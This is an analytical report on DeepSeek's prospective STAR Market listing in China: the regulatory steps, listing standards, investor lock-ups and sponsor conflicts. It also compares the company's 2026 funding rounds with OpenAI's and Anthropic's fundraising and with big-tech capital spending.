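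腾讯科技's *DeepSeek科创板IPO加速，中信或为辅导机构* (2026) is less definite, citing sources who said DeepSeek had been in contact with several leading securities firms, including CITIC Securities. Tencent owns 腾讯科技 and is DeepSeek's largest outside investor, so the sources may be well informed but may also want a listing.

In late September DeepSeek hired its first chief financial officer, Yan Wentao, a former partner at the venture capital arm of the investment firm Hillhouse. 第一财经 reports that observers see the hire as one of the steps in preparing for a listing. But DeepSeek had just raised 51 billion yuan and was about to raise twice as much, so it needed a finance chief anyway, and the appointment on its own is weak evidence of a planned listing.

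第一财经 reports a plan to submit the prospectus at the end of 2026 and list in 2027, while 科创板日报 says only that DeepSeek plans to start the listing process in 2026. These dates conflict less than they seem to, because signing a tutoring agreement in December would count as starting the process, even if the application followed months later.

### From tutoring to trading

During tutoring, a securities firm trains the company's directors, managers and main shareholders in securities law and checks its accounts and internal controls. The company registers the tutoring with the local office of the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC). Zhipu did so in Beijing in April 2025, with the investment bank CICC as its tutor, and planned to finish preparing its application by October, according to The Star's *China AI unicorn Zhipu eyes IPO filing this year after DeepSeek’s success* (2025). Zhipu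 then listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so registering for tutoring does not commit a company to a mainland listing.

Under the CSRC's rules, tutoring should in principle last at least three months. If DeepSeek registered in early December, it would normally finish in March 2027. It could apply in 2026 only if it received an exception or had already registered without journalists noticing. An unnoticed registration is very unlikely, because the CSRC publishes these registrations and much of the Chinese financial press is watching for DeepSeek's.

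DeepSeek also has to become a joint-stock company before it can list. Hangzhou DeepSeek was still registered as a limited liability company in November. It has met the STAR Market's requirement of at least three years of continuous operation since July.

After tutoring, the securities firm vouches for the company as its sponsor and submits the prospectus to the exchange. The exchange decides whether to accept the application, sends written questions, and puts the case to its listing committee. If the committee approves, the CSRC decides whether to register the offering. After registration, the company and its bankers collect bids from professional investors, set a price, and take orders from the public before trading begins. Since 2025 the exchange has let some technology companies answer a first set of questions confidentially, so its review may begin before outsiders see an application.

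The memory maker CXMT and the robot maker Unitree obtained registration in three to six months, according to Yicai Global's *China’s IPO Market Cools in Second Half Amid Tighter Scrutiny* (2026). At that speed, an application filed in March 2027 would be registered between June and September, early enough for a listing that year.

### Listing without a profit

The STAR Market offers five alternative financial standards, and only one requires a profit. The fifth is for companies with little or no revenue. It requires an expected market value of at least 4 billion yuan, a large potential market, any necessary state approvals and some proven results. Drug developers were the first to use it.

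In June, the same week DeepSeek closed its first round, the exchange opened this standard to developers of large AI models. Global Times' *China's top securities regulator to expand support for IPOs in AI field* (2026) reports that CSRC chairman Wu Qing announced the change at a forum in Shanghai. Applicants must already have at least one model in large-scale use, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Issues Review Guidelines on the Application of the Fifth Set* (2026).

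The Chinese text of the guideline, published by 上海证券交易所 (the Shanghai exchange), lists the evidence the exchange looks for: rankings in well-known model tests, numbers of users, recent usage and downloads from open model libraries. DeepSeek would do well on all of these. According to the exchange's explanatory notes, investment by experienced professional investors is also an important consideration in judging a company's standing. DeepSeek had no such investors before June and now has about a dozen, so the two rounds have also strengthened a future application.

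DeepSeek is weakest on the guideline's requirement for a clear commercial plan, which rules out companies whose prospects of making money from their models are plainly insufficient. Liang has told investors that increasing revenue is not a priority, so the prospectus would have to make a stronger commercial case. Applicants must also comply with intellectual property rules, and reviewers could ask about the report that DeepSeek trained a model on OpenAI's output.

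DeepSeek may not need the fifth standard. The fourth also has no profit requirement, and requires an expected market value of 3 billion yuan and revenue of 300 million yuan in the latest financial year. DeepSeek's 2025 revenue of about 48 million yuan was far too low, but according to the leaked accounts, its 2026 revenue passed 300 million yuan before the end of July. Once auditors have signed the 2026 accounts, DeepSeek could apply as an ordinary loss-making company and avoid the special tests for AI developers. That is a good reason to wait a few months, and it fits the reports that the timing depends on the accounts.

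### Votes and partnerships

The AI guideline does not cover voting rights, which fall under the STAR Market's general rules. Those rules let a founder hold special shares with up to ten votes each if the company creates them before it lists. DeepSeek has no such shares. Liang instead controls the outside investors' votes through Hangzhou Chengce.

That arrangement could delay the investors' exit. A controlling shareholder cannot sell for 36 months after a listing, and the CSRC expects holders who act in concert with that shareholder to observe the same period. Both investor partnerships vote as Liang's company decides, so reviewers may well treat them as acting in concert with him. If so, after a listing in mid-2027 the investors would have to wait until mid-2030 to sell, while some of them are counting on late 2029. The wait could be longer if DeepSeek kept making losses, because controlling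 shareholders of unprofitable companies face tighter limits.

Giving the investors their own voting shares before the application would probably solve this. Liang and Ningbo Cheng'en, the partnership he partly owns, would still hold 75.3 percent of the votes. If DeepSeek then sold new shares equal to 10 percent of the enlarged company, they would keep 67.8 percent, just over the two thirds needed for special resolutions. Liang would have to be sure of Ningbo Cheng'en's vote, and any later share sale would take him below the threshold unless he also created special shares.

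腾讯科技 reported in September that DeepSeek would make its ownership structure more standard for the STAR Market, and that the lock-up for second-round investors might be three years instead of five. The November registration shows the same kind of partnership as in June. Either DeepSeek has yet to reorganise or its advisers think the present structure will be accepted.

A mainland applicant must also disclose who ultimately owns its shares and end any arrangement in which one person secretly holds shares for another. Liang's team has already done some of this by checking the backers of every fund in both rounds. Reviewers would look just as closely at Ningbo Cheng'en, which owns almost half of DeepSeek. The prospectus should finally settle how much of Ningbo Cheng'en belongs to Liang.

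### A slower market for new listings

Chinese exchanges accepted 242 listing applications in the first half of 2026 but only six between July and early November, Yicai Global reports. Monthly figures in 中金在线's *10月仅4家上会，A股IPO持续降温* (2026) show that the later stages of the listing process slowed afterwards.

| Companies | July | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a listing committee | 17 | 11 | 9 | 4 |
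| Opened for share orders | 17 | 19 | 16 | 7 |
| Began trading | 14 | 17 | 21 | 9 |

The committees approved 39 of the 40 applications they considered from July to early November, about the same proportion as before. The bottleneck is at the earlier acceptance stage, where the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges accepted no applications in October. Companies already in the queue have also been dropping out, with 43 reviews or registrations ending early since July, compared with 32 in the first half.

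The authorities have not announced a slowdown in new listings, so most explanations come from analysts. Share prices weakened after June, making listings less attractive to companies. New listings also draw money away from existing shares. The analyst Li Leilei told the newspaper 金融投资报, cited by 中金在线, that the regulator is limiting the supply of new shares to let the market recover.

The regulator's statements support her view. On 27 November, hours after the cabinet discussed how to steady the stock market, the regulator promised "more precise" support for good technology companies, provided the market remained stable. It also said it would keep out "fake technology" and companies that inflate their results, according to 金融界's *A股IPO节奏或迎再平衡* (2026).

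Government support does not guarantee a company a listing. Many of the applications that ended early came from chip companies, an industry the government is eager to support. CXMT and Unitree moved quickly, but both had applied before the market cooled, so their cases do not show what happens to a strategic company that applies now. Officials would find it awkward to turn away DeepSeek, China's most famous AI developer, after writing rules for companies like it, but they could still ask it to wait until the market improves.

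The listing's size makes its timing more delicate. A large company listing on the mainland normally has to sell at least 10 percent of its shares. Selling 10 percent of DeepSeek at the second round's price would raise about 67 billion yuan, almost exactly what CXMT raised in July. CXMT's offering was the largest of the year and made up 29 percent of the 229 billion yuan raised by 138 new listings up to 25 November.

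A market insider told 腾讯科技 that DeepSeek could be worth 1.5 to 2.5 trillion yuan after listing, or 2.5 to four times its second-round valuation. The site doesn't show how this estimate was calculated. At that valuation, selling 10 percent of the company would raise 150 to 250 billion yuan, possibly more than all of 2026's new listings combined. A regulator worried about draining money from the market would be unlikely to welcome that, so DeepSeek may have to accept a lower price or get permission to sell a smaller share.

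### What happened to Zhipu and MiniMax

Fortune (2026) says companies regarded as "national champions" tend to list on the mainland first, while large internet companies prefer Hong Kong. DeepSeek's rivals Zhipu and MiniMax both chose Hong Kong. Zhipu sold its shares at HK$116.20 in January, and they later reached HK$2,980, a rise of more than 2,400 percent, according to 金融界's *传DeepSeek拟登陆科创板，聘请中信证券筹备IPO* (2026).

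In July Zhipu sold another 19.78 million new shares for about HK$31.4 billion, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). That is roughly HK$1,590 a share, almost 14 times the listing price but little more than half the peak. The shares of both Zhipu and MiniMax had been falling by October, when The Information reported that DeepSeek feared an AI slump.

Early investors probably contributed to the fall by selling shares. Large investors who reserve shares in a Hong Kong offering usually agree to hold them for six months, and for Zhipu that period would have ended in early July. Anyone who had bought at the listing price then had an enormous profit to protect. But it is hard to say how much they sold or how much that lowered the price, because Zhipu was also issuing new shares that month and Chinese technology stocks were generally falling.

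A similar release of shares at DeepSeek could triple the number available for trading. The two investor partnerships own 24.3 percent of the company, worth about 147 billion yuan at the second round's price. After a 10 percent offering, they would hold about 22 percent, which they could sell once their lock-ups ended.

Mainland rules would slow the selling. Holders of shares bought before a listing may generally sell no more than 1 percent of a company on the open market every 90 days, plus 2 percent in block trades. If regulators counted the two partnerships together, selling everything would take almost two years. Hangzhou Chengce would presumably control the timing as general partner and could spread the sales out further. The share price might still fall before the partnerships can start selling, because other shareholders would know the date and could sell ahead of it.

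### CITIC Securities as adviser and investor

CITIC Securities indirectly owns 1.32 percent of DeepSeek through its investment subsidiary, which put 8 billion yuan into the second round. If CITIC Securities becomes the sponsor, it will have to give a formal opinion on DeepSeek's technology, commercial plans and disclosures while holding a stake that would gain value from a successful listing.

Chinese rules allow a sponsor to own part of its client, but the sponsor must review and disclose the conflict of interest. If the sponsor and its affiliates own more than 7 percent, an unconnected firm has to join as lead sponsor. CITIC Securities' stake is well below that limit. The STAR Market even requires sponsors to buy shares in the offering and hold them for two years, so that they lose money if they set the price too high.

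The older stake, bought for 8 billion yuan at the second round's price, creates a different incentive because it gains from a higher listing price. It is also much larger than the compulsory purchase, which would be at most 1 billion yuan in an offering of this size. If the listing price rose by 10 percent, the stake would gain about 800 million yuan, more than the 670 million yuan the bank would earn from a 1 percent fee on a 67 billion yuan offering.

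The timing of the investment could cause more trouble than the size of the stake. Under industry rules from 2016, a securities firm's investment subsidiary may not buy into a company once the firm has signed on to prepare the company's listing or has begun the work, whichever happens first. The rule is meant to stop banks from demanding cheap shares in return for sponsorship. According to the September report, CITIC Securities was already carrying out due diligence, but the registry did not record its subsidiary as a partner until 17 November.

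There may be an innocent explanation. The subsidiary could have committed to investing before September, or the due diligence could have been for the investment rather than the listing. The wish to invest may even be why the two sides had not signed a tutoring agreement. The regulator may also have relaxed the rule since 2016. If none of these applies, DeepSeek could appoint another sponsor, but CICC, an obvious alternative, bought shares in the same round.

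### Listing soon or waiting

The best argument for an early listing is that it could help DeepSeek keep its staff. For years its employees held options that no outside investor had priced, while Zhipu's shares rose sharply. 金融界 lists researchers who left for Xiaomi, ByteDance and Tencent, one of them for a pay package of nearly 100 million yuan. People familiar with Liang's thinking say he wants to use money from a listing to keep key researchers.

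DeepSeek now hardly needs money from a listing to pay its staff. It had about 300 employees in September, and paying each of them 100 million yuan would use less than a third of the second round. The two rounds have also put a price on employees' stock options, but staff still lack a market in which to sell. A listing would provide one, though they could sell only after their lock-ups expire.

A listing would also make later fundraising easier. Zhipu raised the equivalent of about 27 billion yuan in a July share sale, only six months after it listed. DeepSeek will need sums like that if it builds the rest of Ulanqab, and an AI slump could close the market before then. Officials may also become less welcoming to AI developers.

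DeepSeek has more cash than it can quickly spend, so it can wait to list until its 2026 accounts are ready and the market is stronger. Waiting would also delay the prospectus, which has to describe the company's main suppliers and would raise the question of where DeepSeek gets its Nvidia chips. DeepSeek could ask to withhold trade secrets, as Korrun did, but American officials would still read the rest.

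Liang used to rule out an IPO. In a milder statement, which 第一财经 quotes without a date, he said he was in no hurry to list and did not regard listing as a goal. That position is compatible with a listing that pays for computing and keeps researchers from leaving. It also suggests he would not much mind missing the end-of-year target, and his investors have no votes to hold him to it.

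## The round beside other Chinese and American AI finance

DeepSeek's second round brought in about $15.7 billion, more than any Chinese AI developer had previously raised at once. American companies raise and spend much more. Anthropic raised more than seven times as much in November, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, spends about $15.7 billion every four weeks on servers, buildings and other equipment.

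### Whether it is a record

Yicai Global called the 615.5 billion yuan valuation a record for Chinese AI, but it did not make that claim about the money raised and listed no earlier rounds. China Daily wrote more cautiously in October that the round would rank among China's largest. Both can be right, because China Daily was comparing DeepSeek with all Chinese companies. Alibaba, for example, raised $25 billion when it listed in New York in 2014.

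Before 2026, Chinese model developers rarely raised as much as $1 billion at a time. Moonshot raised slightly more than that in February 2024, in a round led by Alibaba, and MiniMax raised about $600 million the following month. Zhipu raised a little over 8 billion yuan, or $1.2 billion, across all its private rounds. StepFun, a developer in Shanghai, raised about 5 billion yuan in January 2026.

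DeepSeek's first round, in June, was several times larger than any of these, even without Liang's own contribution. Its second round brought in more than three times as much outside money as the first. Moonshot has been raising money again since June, but it would need to raise about 15 times as much as it did in its 2024 round to match DeepSeek's second.

DeepSeek's round was also larger than Chinese AI companies' stock market offerings. Zhipu and MiniMax each raised around $600 million when they listed in Hong Kong in January, and Zhipu raised about $4 billion in a share sale in July. CXMT, which makes memory chips, raised about $10 billion when it listed in July, still less than DeepSeek.

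DeepSeek's record is for money raised by selling shares, and the comparison changes when parent companies' spending is counted. ByteDance pays for its Doubao models out of the profits of its other businesses, so it doesn't need a funding round. In December 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that ByteDance planned about 160 billion yuan of capital spending for 2026, about one and a half times what DeepSeek raised. DeepSeek's record therefore doesn't mean that it has more to spend than any other Chinese AI developer.

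### OpenAI's shrinking target

OpenAI was raising money in the same weeks as DeepSeek, but its target fell while DeepSeek's rose. The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round* reported early talks in September at a valuation of $1.2 trillion or more, after chief executive Sam Altman ruled out a stock market listing in 2026. According to the *Financial Times*, OpenAI set out that month to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion.

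OpenAI cut the valuation first. By 25 October it had lowered it to $1.25 trillion but still wanted up to $30 billion, in a round led by the investment firm Coatue and investors from the United Arab Emirates, according to Dina (2026), *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*. Five days later the *Financial Times* reported that the target was down to about $20 billion. Some investors had reduced their commitments as AI shares fell, according to the summary in Dina (2026), *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*. The Nasdaq index was then 7.8 percent below its record close of 6 October, and Alphabet shares had fallen 12 percent in a day.

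Bloomberg's sources said that investors wired OpenAI the first $11 billion on 6 November and that up to $9 billion more could follow (cited in Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026). OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said soon afterwards that the round remained open, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Ongoing Raise Carries a Valuation Nearly 50% Above March* (2026).

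A month later, on 1 December, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given investors more time to commit to its $20 billion round. According to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026), one financial adviser had found no wealthy clients interested in the round and described "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors. On 6 December, Qué!'s *El Financial Times enfría la ronda de financiación de OpenAI* (2026) reported that the round had still not closed and put OpenAI's third-quarter loss at $13 billion, citing the *Financial Times*.

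Falling share prices explain why investors hesitated in late October, but probably not why they still hesitated in December. OpenAI was seeking a valuation nearly 50 percent higher than in March. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier, and its quarterly performance was almost 20 percent below its own projections, according to a summary on EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). From November, investors who wanted shares in an American AI developer could also buy Anthropic's.

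DeepSeek has raised more in its second round than OpenAI has so far received in its current one. But OpenAI had already raised $122 billion in March from Nvidia, Amazon and about two dozen other investors. OpenAI's current round is small for a company of its size. At the reduced target, it would sell less than 2 percent of itself, whereas DeepSeek sold about 17 percent.

It is surprising that DeepSeek had to turn investors away at a much higher multiple of its revenue, but the two companies mostly draw on different investors. American rules in force since January 2025 restrict US investment in Chinese developers of advanced AI, and Chinese investors have few ways to buy into OpenAI or Anthropic. A Chinese fund that wants a stake in a leading AI developer has only a few to choose from, and DeepSeek is the most famous. DeepSeek had also agreed its price in August, before AI shares fell in October.

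### Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic raised $65 billion privately in May 2026, at a post-money valuation of $965 billion, and went public six months later at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. The price was above the range it had announced, but the valuation was below the $2 trillion that investors had once expected (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Deutscher notes that a few weeks before the IPO, some shareholders had thought even $1.5 trillion unrealistic, and one had suggested a figure closer to $1 trillion. The shares traded above $110 on 1 December, so buyers in the IPO had gained about a third in less than two weeks.

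Anthropic received about $117.6 billion before fees, less than the $119.5 billion reported in headlines, because existing shareholders also sold shares in the public offering. That offering raised $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company, according to its closing announcement (Anthropic, 2026). Seven companies bought another $26.0 billion of shares in a private placement at the same price.

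The seven are AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC's investment company. All of them make chips or rent out computing, so Anthropic's listing raises the same worry about circular financing as DeepSeek's round. The suppliers provided 22 percent of Anthropic's new money, similar to the 26 percent of DeepSeek's that came from CATL, the telecoms operators and the chip investors. In dollars, Anthropic's suppliers put in well over one and a half times DeepSeek's entire round.

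### What the large technology companies spend

Large technology companies can pay for much of their AI computing from their other businesses. They report the cost as capital spending, which is money spent on long-lasting assets such as servers and buildings. The latest capital spending forecasts from Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft total $720 to $740 billion for 2026, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026).

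Other totals are higher because they include more. In July the data company FactSet estimated the big cloud companies' spending at nearly $800 billion, counting finance leases and customer prepayments, according to EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026). Not all of this spending goes on AI. In the third quarter, Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in spending, and much of the rest presumably went on warehouses and deliveries.

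The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more cash that quarter than their businesses generated. Amazon and Alphabet nevertheless expect to spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the total for all four is likely to reach $1 trillion.

Comparable Chinese figures are smaller and older. In November 2025 Alibaba told investors it had spent about 120 billion yuan on AI and cloud infrastructure over the previous four quarters, as part of a three-year plan to spend at least 380 billion. Tencent reported capital spending of 76.8 billion yuan for 2024. ByteDance is not listed and doesn't publish its capital spending, so its figure of 160 billion yuan for 2026 is a plan reported by a newspaper.

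These three amounts add up to about 357 billion yuan, or $53 billion, roughly a fourteenth of the American total. The Chinese companies have probably increased their spending since, but even if all three had doubled it, the four American companies would still be spending about seven times as much.

### The figures side by side

The table converts yuan at 6.7 to the dollar and Hong Kong dollars at 7.8.

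| Company and item | Date or period | Billion US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| **Money raised** | | |
| DeepSeek, second round | October–November 2026 | 15.7 |
| DeepSeek, first round, including Liang's own money | June 2026 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek, first round, outside investors only | June 2026 | 4.6 |
| Moonshot, private round | February 2024 | just over 1 |
| StepFun, private round | January 2026 | 0.7 |
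| MiniMax, private round | March 2024 | 0.6 |
| MiniMax, stock market listing | January 2026 | 0.6 |
| Zhipu, stock market listing | January 2026 | 0.6 |
| Zhipu, sale of new shares | July 2026 | 4.0 |
| OpenAI, private round | March 2026 | 122 |
| OpenAI, current round, received so far | November 2026 | 11 |
| Anthropic, private round | May 2026 | 65 |
| Anthropic, listing and private placement, company's share | November 2026 | 117.6 |
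| **Capital spending in one year** | | |
| Amazon | 2026 forecast | about 220 |
| Alphabet | 2026 forecast | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 2026 forecast | 170 |
| Meta | 2026 forecast | 135–145 |
| ByteDance | 2026 plan, as of December 2025 | 23.9 |
| Alibaba, AI and cloud only | year to September 2025 | 17.9 |
| Tencent | 2024 | 11.5 |

A company may spend the money from a funding round over several years, while capital spending recurs every year. Alphabet is the easiest company to compare, because the vast majority of its capital spending goes on technical infrastructure. The midpoint of its annual forecast is $200 billion, or about $548 million a day. At that rate, Alphabet would spend the equivalent of DeepSeek's $15.7 billion in about 29 days. All four American companies together would spend that amount in less than eight days.

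Such comparisons set a one-time sum against annual spending. At its January-to-July rate, DeepSeek would spend about $2.8 billion a year on infrastructure, and Alphabet spends about 70 times as much. If DeepSeek put the whole second round into infrastructure over three years, the round would provide $5.2 billion a year, and Alphabet would still be spending nearly 40 times as much.

Alphabet is building for its search engine, its video site and the companies that rent its computing, as well as for its own models. EconoTimes notes that Anthropic relies heavily on rented cloud capacity, whereas OpenAI more often buys its own chips and servers. When Anthropic pays a cloud company with money from its listing, the same computing can appear twice in the table, once in Anthropic's fundraising and once in the cloud company's capital spending. Adding the rows together would therefore overstate how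 much American companies have available to spend.

The fundraising rows also exclude revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, more than DeepSeek raised in its second round, and OpenAI's was $10 billion. Both also have large costs. As of July, OpenAI had committed to spend more than $665 billion on chips and data centres, according to The Information, far more than it has raised.

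A dollar also buys less computing in China, where a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips costs more than five times as much as elsewhere. If DeepSeek spent its whole round on these servers, it would get as many as an American company could buy for about $3 billion, which is less than Alphabet spends in six days.

The difference is much smaller for running finished models. By the earlier estimates, three Huawei chips do about as much of this work as one of Nvidia's best and together cost roughly $60,000. Outside China, a B300 with its share of the server costs about $70,000. The Huawei figure excludes servers, so the real costs may be about equal. Electricity and construction are often cheaper in China, which could make DeepSeek's costs lower if Huawei can deliver enough chips.

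### How much the gap matters

One reading of these figures is that Chinese developers are far behind in resources and that even a record round hardly changes this. DeepSeek's behaviour is good evidence for this reading. Liang reportedly gave up his rule against outside money because he thought DeepSeek needed far more computing power, and the company has blamed limits on its service on a shortage of advanced computing. If DeepSeek could have made up for missing chips with clever methods, it would have had little reason to sell almost a quarter of itself in five months.

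The other reading is that DeepSeek needs less money because it uses computing more efficiently. R1 is evidence for this, since training it and its base model cost only about $6 million. That sum covers the computing for the training runs but not research, failed experiments or salaries, so it can't be compared with an American company's total budget. But it shows that a leading model did not require a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

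Prices are also evidence of DeepSeek's efficiency. Even at peak hours, DeepSeek charges less than a sixth as much for V4-Pro output as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5, and its high API margin suggests that it isn't selling at a loss. But the price difference overstates DeepSeek's efficiency, since Anthropic's price also includes a profit margin, and customers may pay more for Opus because it does better work.

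The case for efficiency is therefore strongest for serving users. Huawei's chips give DeepSeek about as much computing for its money as American companies get, and its methods let it do more with it. DeepSeek still depends on Nvidia for training, where it would have to be five times as efficient just to make up for the price of the servers.

DeepSeek also publishes many of its methods, so American developers can adopt them and apply them to far more chips. More efficient methods then lower everyone's costs without closing the gap. They would help DeepSeek catch up only if its competitors got diminishing returns from extra computing or were slow to copy them.

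Some of DeepSeek's savings may also depend on American spending. Reaching a level of ability usually costs less once another company has shown that it is possible. If DeepSeek did use OpenAI's output to develop one of its models, as The Information reported, OpenAI in effect paid part of the cost of that model. That would help DeepSeek stay close behind the leaders at low cost, but it could not overtake them this way.
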